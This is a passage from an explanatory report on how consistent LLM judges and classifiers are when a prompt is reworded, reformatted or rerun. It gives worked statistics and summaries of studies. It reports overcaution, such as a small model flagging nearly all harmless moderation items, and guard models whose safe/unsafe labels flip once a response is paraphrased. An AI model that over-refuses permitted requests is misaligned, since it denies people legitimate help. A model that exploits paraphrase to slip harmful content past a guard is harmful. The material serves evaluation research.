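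The questions were also chosen to be difficult, since they had divided the judges. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The model had just weighed the arguments differently. The unstable questions varied from model to model, so a tester can't use one list of them for every model. Only 24 questions were unstable for all three models, though that is about twice as many as chance would produce.

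A newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, was much more consistent on a different task. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), it judged whether AI agents that hadn't finished reading some files had admitted this, left it out or misreported it. It judged each of 774 records eight times on identical input, and gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of them. A single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. The same set of verdicts is therefore 8.9% inconsistent by the any-flip measure and 2.3% by the minority share. Nobody had picked these records for being close calls, so the comparison with the legal questions doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the model.

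This noise should be worst in borderline cases. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much the hardware and the number of requests processed at once alter the probabilities a model uses to pick its words. The effect was negligible for words with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

A tester who relies on majority verdicts needs more than a few runs. In Yagubyan's data, a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict from 50 runs required 11 runs on average, and 15 for the questions with the most erratic answers.

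### Subtracting the noise

Pairwise disagreement splits exactly into a part that comes from repeat-run noise and a part that comes from the wording.

Let $p$ be the chance that the model approves the kettle request under a particular wording. This chance varies from wording to wording, and $\bar p$ is its average. Two runs of the same wording disagree if one approves and the other denies, which has probability $2p(1-p)$. Averaged over all the wordings, that is

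$$D_{\text{same}} = 2\left(\bar p - \overline{p^2}\right)$$

Now draw a wording at random for each run. Each run then has a chance $\bar p$ of approving, so the two disagree with probability

$$D_{\text{across}} = 2\bar p(1-\bar p) = 2\left(\bar p - \bar p^2\right)$$

Subtracting the first from the second leaves

$$D_{\text{across}} - D_{\text{same}} = 2\left(\overline{p^2} - \bar p^2\right) = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

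The difference is twice the variance of $p$. It is zero if every wording gives the same chance of approval, however noisy the model is.

Suppose the model approves the request 90% of the time in the customer's wording and 50% of the time in a paraphrase. The average approval rate is 0.7, so two runs with randomly drawn wordings disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Repeated runs of the same wording disagree with probability 0.18 for the first wording and 0.50 for the second, which averages 0.34. That 0.34 is noise, and it makes up about four fifths of the disagreement in this example. The remaining 0.08 comes from the difference in wording. The variance gives the same result. Each approval rate is 0.2 from the average, so the variance is 0.04, and twice that is 0.08.

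In the derivation, both runs can draw the same wording. If a tester instead always compares the customer's wording with the paraphrase, the two disagree half the time, and the excess over repeats is 0.16 instead of 0.08. With many wordings, the two methods give nearly the same excess, but with only two, the second method gives double the first, so testers need to state which they used.

Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, prove the same split for any number of possible verdicts. They illustrate it with two judges that each choose answer A half the time. The first chooses between A and B at random, with equal probability, under every wording. The second always chooses A under half the wordings and always chooses B under the rest. Both have an overall disagreement of 0.5, but it comes entirely from noise for the first judge and entirely from wording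 for the second.

The tester never sees $p$, only a few verdicts per wording, so wordings can appear to differ when they don't. If a model approves at random half the time under every wording, and the tester runs each wording twice, some wordings will get two approvals and others two denials. Feng and colleagues correct for this when they estimate how often verdicts on the same wording agree, by comparing each run only with other runs and never with itself. Two runs per wording are enough for the correction. To test it, they labelled identical prompts as different wordings, so that the true effect was zero. The uncorrected estimate was 0.041 and the corrected one was −0.005. On another set of questions, the correction reversed which of two models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma-3, appeared more sensitive to wording.

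### Why temperature zero can mislead

Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the variation between repeat runs, but it may increase the effect of wording. Suppose the model approves the kettle 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under another. Repeats of the same wording disagree 48% of the time, and the difference in wording adds 2 percentage points, for a total of 50%. At temperature zero the model always picks its most probable word, so it approves every time under the first wording and denies every time under the second. Repeats now always agree, and the total disagreement is still 50%, but all of it comes from the wording.

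Feng and colleagues found this pattern in real models choosing the better of two answers. When they lowered the temperature of Qwen3.6-27B from 1 to 0, disagreement between repeats fell from 0.354 to 0.006, while disagreement due to wording rose nearly fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054. A tester who measured only agreement across wordings would have seen it improve from 0.57 to 0.71, because the drop in noise outweighed the rise in sensitivity to wording. A Gemma model showed a smaller increase in sensitivity. The increase also held up on new questions and new wordings.

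The reverse mistake is to assume that a noisy model ignores wording. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 model judges the same items under two instructions with the same meaning but different wording. They also repeated the instructions unchanged to see how often each judge agreed with itself. On yes-or-no questions about whether a statement was true, which come closest to approve-or-deny decisions, agreement was on average 5.7 percentage points lower across rewordings than across repeats.

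When Bellibatlu and colleagues had models rate a summary from 1 to 5, Llama 3 8B gave the same rating on every repeat but on only 66.8% of rewordings, a drop of 33 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash, in one of two set-ups, gave the same rating on 63.0% of repeats and 62.8% of rewordings, a drop of 0.2 points. Rewording the instruction changed DeepSeek's rating slightly more often than Llama's, so comparing only the drops would wrongly favour DeepSeek. Noise had moved DeepSeek's probabilities of giving a particular rating towards the middle under both wordings, which left little room for them to differ. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret the drop when a judge gives the same answer on less than 90% of repeats.

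The same subtraction works for other changes to the prompt. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* removes repeat-run noise from the differences between question forms, using a convention engineers developed for checking measuring instruments. When the order of the options matters, repeats alone can make a judge look much more consistent than it is. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for self-agreement on repeats. But when each pair of answers appeared in both orders, Qwen chose the answer in one position 69% of the time, and Gemini 62.5%.

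### Dividing up the variance

A score can change with the model and the cases, as well as with wording and noise. Generalizability theory separates many such sources of variation at once. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) contrasts it with classical test theory, which combines all error into a single term. Generalizability theory gives raters, test items and occasions a term each, so researchers can see which one to improve.

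Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies the theory to language models under the name "total evaluation error". Leaving out the terms for temperature, the equation is

$$Y_{ivm}^{(r)} = \mu + \alpha_i + \phi_v + \lambda_m + (\alpha\phi)_{iv} + (\alpha\lambda)_{im} + (\phi\lambda)_{vm} + \epsilon_{ivm} + \rho_{ivm}^{(r)}$$

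For the shop, $Y$ is 1 if model $m$ approves request $i$ under wording $v$ of the instructions on run $r$, and 0 if the model denies it. The overall approval rate is $\mu$. Some requests are easier to approve than others ($\alpha_i$), some wordings lead all the models to approve more often ($\phi_v$), and some models approve more often than others ($\lambda_m$). The terms in brackets are interactions. For example, $(\alpha\phi)_{iv}$ is large if one wording raises approvals for customers who were in hospital and lowers them for customers whose train was late. Any more complicated pattern is included in $\epsilon$, and $\rho$ is the noise between repeat runs.

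Statisticians call this a mixed model because it has both random and fixed factors. Messing treats the requests and wordings in a test as random because they are a sample of those that might have come up, and models and temperatures as fixed because people choose them deliberately.

Once a pilot study has supplied the variance of each term, the tester can project how precise a larger study would be. For an average over $N$ requests, $V$ wordings, $M$ models and $R$ runs, again without the temperature terms, the variance is

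$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\alpha}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\phi}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\lambda}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\alpha\phi}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\alpha\lambda}}{NM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\phi\lambda}}{VM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\epsilon}}{NVM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\rho}}{NVMR}$$

Adding requests increases $N$, which shrinks every term that has $N$ underneath but leaves the terms for wording, model and their interaction unchanged. A study with one wording and one model can therefore gather thousands of requests and produce a precise estimate of the wrong number. Messing demonstrated this by having three model judges score matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models, under five wordings of the instructions. He took the average over all the judges and wordings as the true value. Intervals based on one judge and one wording should have contained that value 95% of the time,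 but with 2,000 matches they did so only 78% of the time, less often than with 100 matches. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes a similar point about ranking AI systems. If judges disagree about which system is better, adding judges can remove that disagreement, but adding test items can't.

Messing's main safety example uses AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models give dangerous answers in 12 categories of hazard. Three model judges labelled 141 answers as safe or unsafe under several wordings of the judging instructions. About 94% of the labels were "safe", and most of the disagreement was over the few borderline answers.

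| Source of variation | Share of the variance of the average score |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between answers within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular answers (item by judge) | 16.7% |
| Wordings affecting judges differently (prompt by judge) | 12.4% |
| Wording alone | under 0.5% |
| Repeat-run noise | under 0.5% |

Using more judges helps when estimating the average safety score. Messing projects that three judges and three wordings, with one run each, would cut the standard error by 49% compared with a baseline of one judge and one wording, at nine times the cost. Running five wordings eight times each with the same three judges would cut it only 5% further, at 120 times the baseline cost.

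### A steady average can hide unsteady verdicts

The table's percentages are shares of the variance of an average. Averaging hides the kind of inconsistency that matters to a customer, so the table does not show that single verdicts are stable.

Suppose the shop's model decided every refund by coin toss. Over 10,000 requests, its approval rate would nearly always be within a percentage point of 50%. Repeat-run noise would add almost nothing to the uncertainty about that rate, yet two identical requests would get different verdicts half the time. The projection formula divides the noise term by all four sample sizes, so the term becomes very small in any large study. Messing notes that repeat-run noise is large for individual items and small only in the average.

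His estimates of the noise variance across hazard categories range from 0.001 for specialised advice to 0.033 for sex crimes. For a yes-or-no verdict, this variance is the average of $p(1-p)$. Two runs on the same answer would disagree at twice that rate, or about 0.2% of the time for specialised advice and 6.6% for sex crimes.

The figure for wording needs the same caution, and also because it can be zero even when a change in wording flips every verdict. Suppose the model approves every kettle and denies every toaster when the policy is written in paragraphs, and does the opposite when it is written in bullet points. With equal numbers of kettles and toasters, the approval rate is 50% under both layouts, so the effect of wording alone is zero. All of the disagreement belongs to the interaction between item and wording, which also shrinks as the number of items grows.

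A shop that uses only one model has another reason not to rely on the 0.5% figure, which describes shifts that the three judges shared. When a new wording makes one judge stricter and another more lenient, the effect counts toward the 12.4% for "prompt by judge". A shop with only one model would see that interaction as an effect of wording.

The shares of variance also depend on what the researcher chose to vary. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, Messing found that wording explained 2.7% of the variance across four versions of the instructions. He had excluded a fifth version that didn't ask for a letter as the answer. Many responses to that version were cut off before the model gave a letter, and counting them as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. Results from other studies differ just as widely. Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half the variance in performance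 to changes that keep the meaning. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original a model's ideas were but only 4% of the variance in how many ideas it produced.

Breaking down the variance in individual scores comes closer to measuring what a customer experiences. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models score 1,946 discussions between company managers and analysts on 13 measures, such as how positive the managers sounded. Real differences between the texts that the models agreed on accounted for 34.4% of the variance. Consistent differences between models accounted for 33.4%, and differences between models that varied from text to text accounted for the remaining 32.2%. Spelling out the task did not help. The most explicit instruction was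 to count specific words, such as names, dates and amounts, and divide by the length of the text, yet only 4% of the variance in that measure reflected differences between the texts. But counting through thousands of words is itself hard for a model, so this result may be weak evidence about explicit rules that require no counting.

Researchers can also break down errors, rather than scores, by source. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, asked 16 models to rate maths lessons from transcripts and compared the ratings with how much the pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt explained only about 15% of the error, and the models agreed with one another more than with expert human raters. Switching models or rewording the prompt would have fixed little, because the models made many of the same mistakes.

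For the shop, a pilot of 100 real requests, each in five wordings with two runs per wording, takes 1,000 calls to the model. That is enough to estimate the flip rate per variant, the any-flip rate, and the separate contributions of wording and noise. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) recommends setting the number of wordings, runs and models in advance, partly so that nobody can keep trying prompts until they get the result they want. The shop needs the second run per wording to tell whether a customer lost a refund because of the phrasing or because of random variation between runs, even though the extra run barely improves the average in Messing's projections.

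## What happens when the instructions are reworded or reformatted

A shop usually writes its instructions once and uses them for every request, so the wording doesn't favor one customer over another who writes on the same day. But if the model's verdicts depend on that wording, details that nobody meant to matter, such as a colon or the order of two options, can change how strict the shop is. A customer who was refused a refund on Monday might have received one on Tuesday, after someone tidied the prompt.

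To measure the effect, a tester keeps the kettle request fixed and changes only the text around it, without changing what the rule means. (Rewriting a rule to settle a disputed meaning is a different exercise.)

### Colons, capitals and line breaks

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that layout alone can change a model's answers. The paper's tool, FormatSpread, breaks a prompt's layout into labels such as "Passage", separators such as a colon, and slots for the text. It then varies the separators, spacing, capitals and numbering styles. The wording of the labels never changes, so "Passage:" can become "PASSAGE -" but not "Text:". Because the wording is fixed, it is safe to assume that all the layouts mean the same thing.

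The tool reports the gap between the best and worst layouts:

$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i) - \min_i m(p_i)$$

Here $m(p_i)$ is the model's accuracy on a task under layout $p_i$. Testing 320 layouts on 1,000 cases would take 320,000 model calls per task, but FormatSpread uses 40,000. It tries layouts in small batches, keeps a running estimate of each one's accuracy, and uses most of its calls on layouts that could still be the best. After half the calls, it starts looking for the worst layout instead.

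Across 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, the median spread in accuracy between prompt layouts was 17.1 percentage points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5. These medians don't show that GPT-3.5 was steadier, because Sclar and colleagues had to score it differently. The spread was much larger in one task, where a smaller LLaMA model sorted short passages into four types of stereotype. It was right 4.3% of the time when colons followed the words "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% of the time when spaces replaced the colons. Random guessing would have scored 25%.

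The spread also sets a minimum for the number of changed answers. If accuracy is 77% under one layout and 60% under another, at least 17% of the answers must differ. More may differ if some answers change from wrong to right and offset others that change from right to wrong. Like the any-flip rate, the spread grows as the tester tries more layouts. Going from 10 layouts to 20 would raise it by at least five points on about 17% of tasks.

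Layouts that suited one model often didn't suit another, so recommending a single good layout wouldn't have fixed the problem. Improving a layout step by step didn't work either. When Sclar and colleagues made two small changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, which is what we would expect if the three accuracy scores were in random order.

### Typos, padding and paraphrases

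Romanou and colleagues built Brittlebench partly to find out whether larger and newer models were still affected by such changes. It alters exam questions for language models in four ways. Word-level noise adds typos and stray spaces, splits or merges words, or deletes small words such as "of". Padding puts spaces, quotation marks or blank lines before and after the question. Augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase. Paraphrasing uses GPT-4o to reword the question.

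The table gives the percentage points of accuracy that each model lost under the worst alteration of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice exams.

| Model | Word-level noise | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
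| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Paraphrasing cost the models little or no accuracy except for GPT-5, which lost about fifteen times as much as Claude. GPT-5 did almost no reasoning before each answer and might have done better with more. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy varied by 3.2 points between its best and worst paraphrases, and its loss was zero only because the worst one happened to be no worse than the original.

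The word-level figures come from tests with heavy noise, in which each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo by default. A shop wouldn't publish a policy with that many typos, so these results bear more on customers' messages than on instructions. Step-by-step reasoning helped Claude only a little, reducing its average loss across three kinds of word-level noise from 2.79 points to 2.38.

Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in right and wrong answers into two parts. Let $Y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $p_i$ be the share of variants of question $i$ that the model gets right. Then

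$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{item}} + \underbrace{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}_{\text{prompt}}$$

The item part is large when the model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. The prompt part is large when the model gets the same question right with some prompts and wrong with others. The prompt part equals half the pairwise disagreement, calculated from whether each answer is right or wrong instead of from the verdicts.

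The prompt part made up about half the total for most of the open models and more than a quarter for Claude and GPT-5. These shares are upper limits, because each variant ran only once and any random variation between runs is counted as an effect of the prompt.

The share of variance that comes from the prompt is easy to misread as the rate at which rewording changes answers. If a model is right 90% of the time, its total variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If a quarter of that comes from the prompt, two random variants of a question will disagree about 4.5% of the time. For a model that is right 60% of the time, with half the variance coming from the prompt, they will disagree 24% of the time, which is more than five times as often even though the share has only doubled.

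None of these figures measures how often a verdict under a policy would change. An exam question doesn't have a separate policy and case, so a paraphrase rewords everything at once. Accuracy is also an average, so it can stay the same while some answers become correct and others become incorrect.

### A moderation policy with its labels swapped

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) comes closer to testing rule application. The models read a prompt, a conversation or a description of an action, and choose between (A) flag it as unsafe and (B) do not flag it. In the main test, Llama-3.1-8B appeared overcautious, wrongly flagging 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B appeared lax, missing 54% of the harmful ones.

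Hu then checked whether those tendencies persisted when the instructions changed. One version reworded the policy instruction but kept the same options. Another swapped the letters, so that (A) meant "do not flag" and (B) meant "flag". Four small open models judged about 200 items from each of three test sets. XSTest includes harmless prompts that tend to provoke needless refusals, Ethics contains moral and immoral actions, and WildGuard contains ordinary and harmful prompts, some written to get past safety measures.

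Each cell below gives the percentage of harmless items flagged, then the percentage of harmful items missed.

| Model and test set | Original | Reworded policy | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 97 / 0 | 49 / 1 | 33 / 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Ethics | 100 / 0 | 93 / 3 | 42 / 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Ethics | 12 / 47 | 12 / 51 | 20 / 25 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Ethics | 26 / 6 | 30 / 6 | 4 / 46 |
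| Gemma-2-9B, WildGuard | 25 / 12 | 30 / 7 | 6 / 30 |
| OLMo-2-7B, XSTest | 9 / 16 | 14 / 4 | 5 / 25 |
| OLMo-2-7B, Ethics | 3 / 80 | 6 / 50 | 73 / 2 |
| OLMo-2-7B, WildGuard | 5 / 33 | 17 / 24 | 31 / 9 |

Hu counts a model as over-flagging when the first number is higher and under-flagging when the second is higher. Rewording the policy reversed the direction of error in one of the 12 combinations of model and test set, OLMo on XSTest, which went from under-flagging to over-flagging. Swapping the letters reversed it in four combinations. Gemma went from over-flagging to under-flagging on Ethics and WildGuard, and OLMo did the opposite on the same two sets.

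The count of 11 out of 12 understates the effect of rewording the policy. Llama still over-flagged on XSTest, but its false alarms fell from 97% to 49%. Rewording the policy must have changed the verdict on at least 48 of the 100 harmless prompts. Random variation can't explain such a large change, since Hu found in the main test that repeating the runs with different random seeds barely changed the error rates.

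On Ethics, OLMo chose (B) for more than four-fifths of the actions, both when (B) meant "do not flag" and when the options were swapped so that (B) meant "flag". Its apparent leniency toward immoral actions was therefore largely a preference for the second option. The swap changed its verdict on at least 70% of the moral actions and 78% of the immoral ones. Llama flagged every moral action when "flag" was option (A) but only 42% after the swap, so some of its apparent caution was a preference for (A).

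Qwen was steadier under the new wording, with no rate moving by more than four points on any of the three sets. But its misses on Ethics nearly halved after the letters were swapped. Hu therefore keeps the wording and letters fixed when comparing models, which gives every model the same prompt but can't show how a model would behave under a different one. The test also used only one rewording, and models of this size are far weaker than those a large platform could use today.

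### Nine ways to ask about a trampoline

In the US case *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a contractor had installed an in-ground trampoline, a child was injured on it, and the court had to consider whether the work counted as "landscaping" under his insurance. Judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots what the word ordinarily means and argued in a separate opinion that such queries could help courts. *Prompting from the bench* tests that idea by asking 15 models about 138 insurance scenarios, using nine forms of the question.

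Fourteen of the models were open, many with little training beyond pretraining on large amounts of text, and the other was GPT-4. The researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to "yes" and "no" (or the two option letters) as its next word. This avoids the randomness of picking a word but gives the model no chance to reason.

Only 9 of the 2,070 model-scenario pairs produced the same verdict under all nine forms. Requiring all nine verdicts to match exaggerates the inconsistency of the better models. GPT-4's verdict changed at least once on 133 of the 138 scenarios (96%), but its answers split eight to one on 63 of those and seven to two on another 57. On average, only 18% of its answers differed from its majority verdict.

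The nine forms also differ in what they require. The table shows how often each form produced the minority verdict, the verdict the same model gave less often on the same scenario. The questions are shortened and use the trampoline example.

| Question form | Negated or reversed | Minority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | No | 9% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | No | 13% |
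| Is John not covered? | Yes | 24% |
| A. John is not covered. B. John is covered. | No | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | No | 24% |
| A. John is covered. B. John is not covered. | No | 39% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | Yes | 44% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | Yes | 50% |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | Yes | 61% |

The four negated or reversed forms produced the minority verdict 45% of the time on average, compared with 22% for the others. To answer them, a model has to decide whether the insurance covers John and then work out whether that makes the answer yes or no. A model can read the policy the same way every time and still get the second step wrong. If it decides John is covered but misses the "dis" in "disagree", it will answer "yes", which counts as a verdict against him. These forms therefore test logic as well as consistency,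 and a shop can avoid most of these errors by asking a question that isn't negated or reversed.

Plainly worded questions still produce some inconsistency. The minority share was 39% with the two lettered options in one order and 24% with them swapped, though the question was otherwise the same. When the researchers left out the four forms with the highest shares, the remaining five gave a unanimous verdict in only 33% of cases. One of those five still contained a "not", so the unanimous rate for harmless changes alone would be at least 33%, but the study doesn't report it.

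Some models were consistent because they did not distinguish between cases. When asked the plain yes-or-no question, three of the 15 gave the same verdict on all 138 scenarios. One of them, Llama-8B-Instruct, always answered that the person was not covered.

The researchers also compared the models with people, using an earlier survey that had collected about 30 answers to each scenario. They checked whether a model leaned further towards "covered" when more people did. GPT-4 did best, and only on the plain question, where its leaning explained 60% of the variation in the human answers. It could predict the majority's verdict 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always predicting "covered", but only with a cut-off that the researchers set using the human answers.

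In one case that GPT-4 got wrong, a sculptor's bathtub cracked and leaked paint through the floor. Her insurance policy covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured paying the claim, but only 17% of people did.

The people in the survey answered only one version of the question, so nobody knows how often they would have contradicted themselves if asked whether they disagreed that John was not covered. The comparison therefore measures the models' accuracy but provides no human benchmark for consistency.

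### Two thousand paraphrases of five questions

Nine question forms might happen to include several bad ones. Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) used far more wordings and far fewer cases. According to *Prompting from the bench*, Choi took five contract disputes from an earlier article that was optimistic about large language models and had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each. He found that, in several models, the probabilities of the two possible answers varied considerably with the wording.

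The study's 10,000 prompts give a detailed picture of those five disputes but much less evidence about any other dispute, because extra paraphrases don't make up for a shortage of cases. Claude also reworded the whole scenario, including the disputed term, sometimes substantially. Such a paraphrase can easily change a fact that matters, as "didn't come in sooner" does in the kettle request.

*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) raises a different objection, that Choi reports how widely the probabilities vary but not how often the verdict flips. If a model's probability of approving the kettle refund ranges from 0.55 to 0.95 over 2,000 wordings, approval is always the more likely answer, but if it ranges only from 0.45 to 0.55, the favoured verdict may change often. Wide variation is still a concern, since a model that samples its answers would approve far more often at 0.95 than at 0.55. However,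 a study of consistency should count verdicts, because a verdict is what the customer receives.

### How much of this is bad scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that researchers have blamed models for faults in the scoring. Scoring software often accepts only one exact form of an answer. If that form is "B" and the model writes "the second option", the software marks a correct answer wrong, and a new prompt template may produce more such answers. Another common method doesn't have the model write an answer, but compares the probabilities of the option letters as the next word, even when the model would have begun a sentence with "The".

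They gave seven models questions from six exams under 12 prompt templates, then scored the answers both in the usual way and with another language model, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On a science exam called ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With a model as the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Accuracy on a maths exam whose scoring software already recognised equivalent expressions varied little under either method, as their explanation predicts.

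The result seriously challenges the older figures, including both of FormatSpread's medians. Sclar and colleagues scored GPT-3.5 by matching the start of its answer and LLaMA by comparing probabilities, and Hua and colleagues distrust both methods. The scoring method also mattered in FormatSpread's own data, where a single change of layout moved accuracy by five points or more 24% of the time with answer matching but only 11% with probabilities.

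Even so, *Flaw or Artifact?* contains evidence that answers can change while accuracy stays stable. People checked the answers to 50 questions from each exam under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. On ARC-Challenge, where Gemma's accuracy hardly moved, the figure was 14%. Hua and colleagues read these results as showing minimal variation, and for ranking models they may be right. The 27% includes every question with any disagreement across the 12 templates, so the share of individual answers that differed from the majority for their question could be anywhere from about 2% to 14%. The top of that range would be a high rate for someone whose refund depends on one answer.

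The objection applies more to Brittlebench than to Safety-Flag. Brittlebench tells models to put the final letter inside a marked tag and reads only what is there. A model that left out the tag when the question was wrapped in quotation marks would presumably lose the point, which may explain part of the large losses from padding. In Safety-Flag, the software read all but 2 of 8,388 answers, so poor extraction can't account for the moderation results.

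*Prompting from the bench* falls in between, because it relies on next-word probabilities. The researchers read all 1,242 answers that Llama-70B wrote out and found 14 that might not match the requested format. That is far too few to explain why the share of "covered" verdicts from the Llama-70B models shifted by about 45 points between "do you agree that John is covered?" and the same question with "not" added. But the method also prevents a model from reasoning before it answers, which seems to matter. *Prompting from the bench* describes a follow-up in which Petersen and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 was relatively robust to changes in the question when it could reason, although it still often differed from people.

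The better evidence on stronger models suggests that harmless rewording has a modest effect. Claude Opus 4.5 lost less than half a point to paraphrases, and Messing found that wording alone had little effect on average safety scores. But GPT-5 lost 5.66 points with minimal thinking, which is a reason not to assume that every recent model is robust to rewording. These results also measure accuracy or averages, so they don't show how often a strong model reverses a refund decision when the shop rewords its policy.

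An answer that the shop's software misreads is still a failure for the shop, because the customer with the kettle doesn't get paid. But a misread answer calls for better software or a stricter answer format, while a real change in the model's decision may call for a different model. If the tester keeps the full text of every answer, they can read the cases where the recorded verdict changed and see which problem caused it.

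## What happens when the case is reworded or one fact is changed

When a model's answers depend on how customers write, two people who ask on the same day for the same reason can get different answers. To measure this, a tester keeps the policy and the question fixed and changes only the wording or one fact in the customer's message.

### Six guard models judge reworded responses

Many guard models return a score as well as a label, which makes them a convenient place to start. Pinneri and Louizos tested six guard models that estimate the probability that a chatbot's response is safe and label it safe at 0.5 or above. They reworded each response several times and counted it as flipped if at least one paraphrase got the opposite label from the original. The figures below are these any-flip rates, and each column covers the responses whose original wording scored in the range shown.

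| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Ambiguous (0.25 to 0.75) | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

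The three groups probably differ greatly in size. Granite 8B's rate of 0.06% requires at least 1,500 confidently safe responses, because one flip in a smaller group would give a higher rate. But Llama Guard's 83.3% could be just five responses out of six.

A model's overall flip rate depends heavily on how many responses fall into each group. Suppose Llama Guard 3 8B rates 980 of 1,000 responses as confidently safe, 12 as ambiguous and 8 as confidently unsafe. At the rates in the table, about 16 of them, or 1.6%, would flip. Pinneri and Louizos report an average flip rate of 44.5% for the same model, but this is the unweighted average of its rates for the three groups, so a handful of ambiguous responses count as much as all the safe ones.

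The first column is the most worrying because it suggests that a harmful response often passes once someone rewords it. Some of those flips may occur because the paraphrase changed the meaning, though. The study pairs "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" with "They should go back to their own country". The first could be a statement about immigration law, while the second is a familiar taunt, so a guard that scores them differently (0.50 and 0.02) may be picking up a real difference that the paraphraser missed.

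A small set of refusals that people wrote and checked by hand avoids this objection. A refusal is safe whatever the user asked for. Llama Guard 3 8B usually rated refusals as safe, giving "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" an average safety score of 0.98. But after at least one user prompt, its scores for that sentence and for a longer refusal with the same meaning differed by 0.96.

### Why flips gather near the decision boundary

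Suppose a refund model turns each message into a number $s$, approving if it is positive and denying if it is negative. The log-odds of approval, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, behaves this way. Rewording the message moves $s$ up or down by a random amount of typical size $\sigma$. If those shifts follow a normal distribution, the chance that one paraphrase reverses the verdict is

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|s|}{\sigma}\right)$$

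where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take $\sigma = 1$. A request with $s = 0.5$, which means a 62% chance of approval, flips on 31% of paraphrases. At $s = 2$ (88%) the rate is about 2%, and at $s = 4$ (98%) it is 0.003%. The wording moves all three requests by the same typical amount, but only the first is close enough to zero for the move to matter. Five independent paraphrases would flip that first request at least once 84% of the time.

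This explains the gap between the ambiguous and confidently safe columns, but it doesn't explain the high rates in the first column as well. Paraphrases that soften harsh language would move scores in one direction instead of at random. The "confidently unsafe" responses may also have been closer to the boundary than the label implies, since a score of 0.25 is only 1.1 below zero in log-odds.

The same pattern appears in agents built on stronger models. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) reports that framing mainly affected close calls. When the researchers presented a risk as a report the model had discovered, rather than as diffuse background evidence, 48% to 80% of the selected decisions changed, depending on the model. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) reports that close calls are also the ones that follow the recorded verdicts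 of similar past cases.

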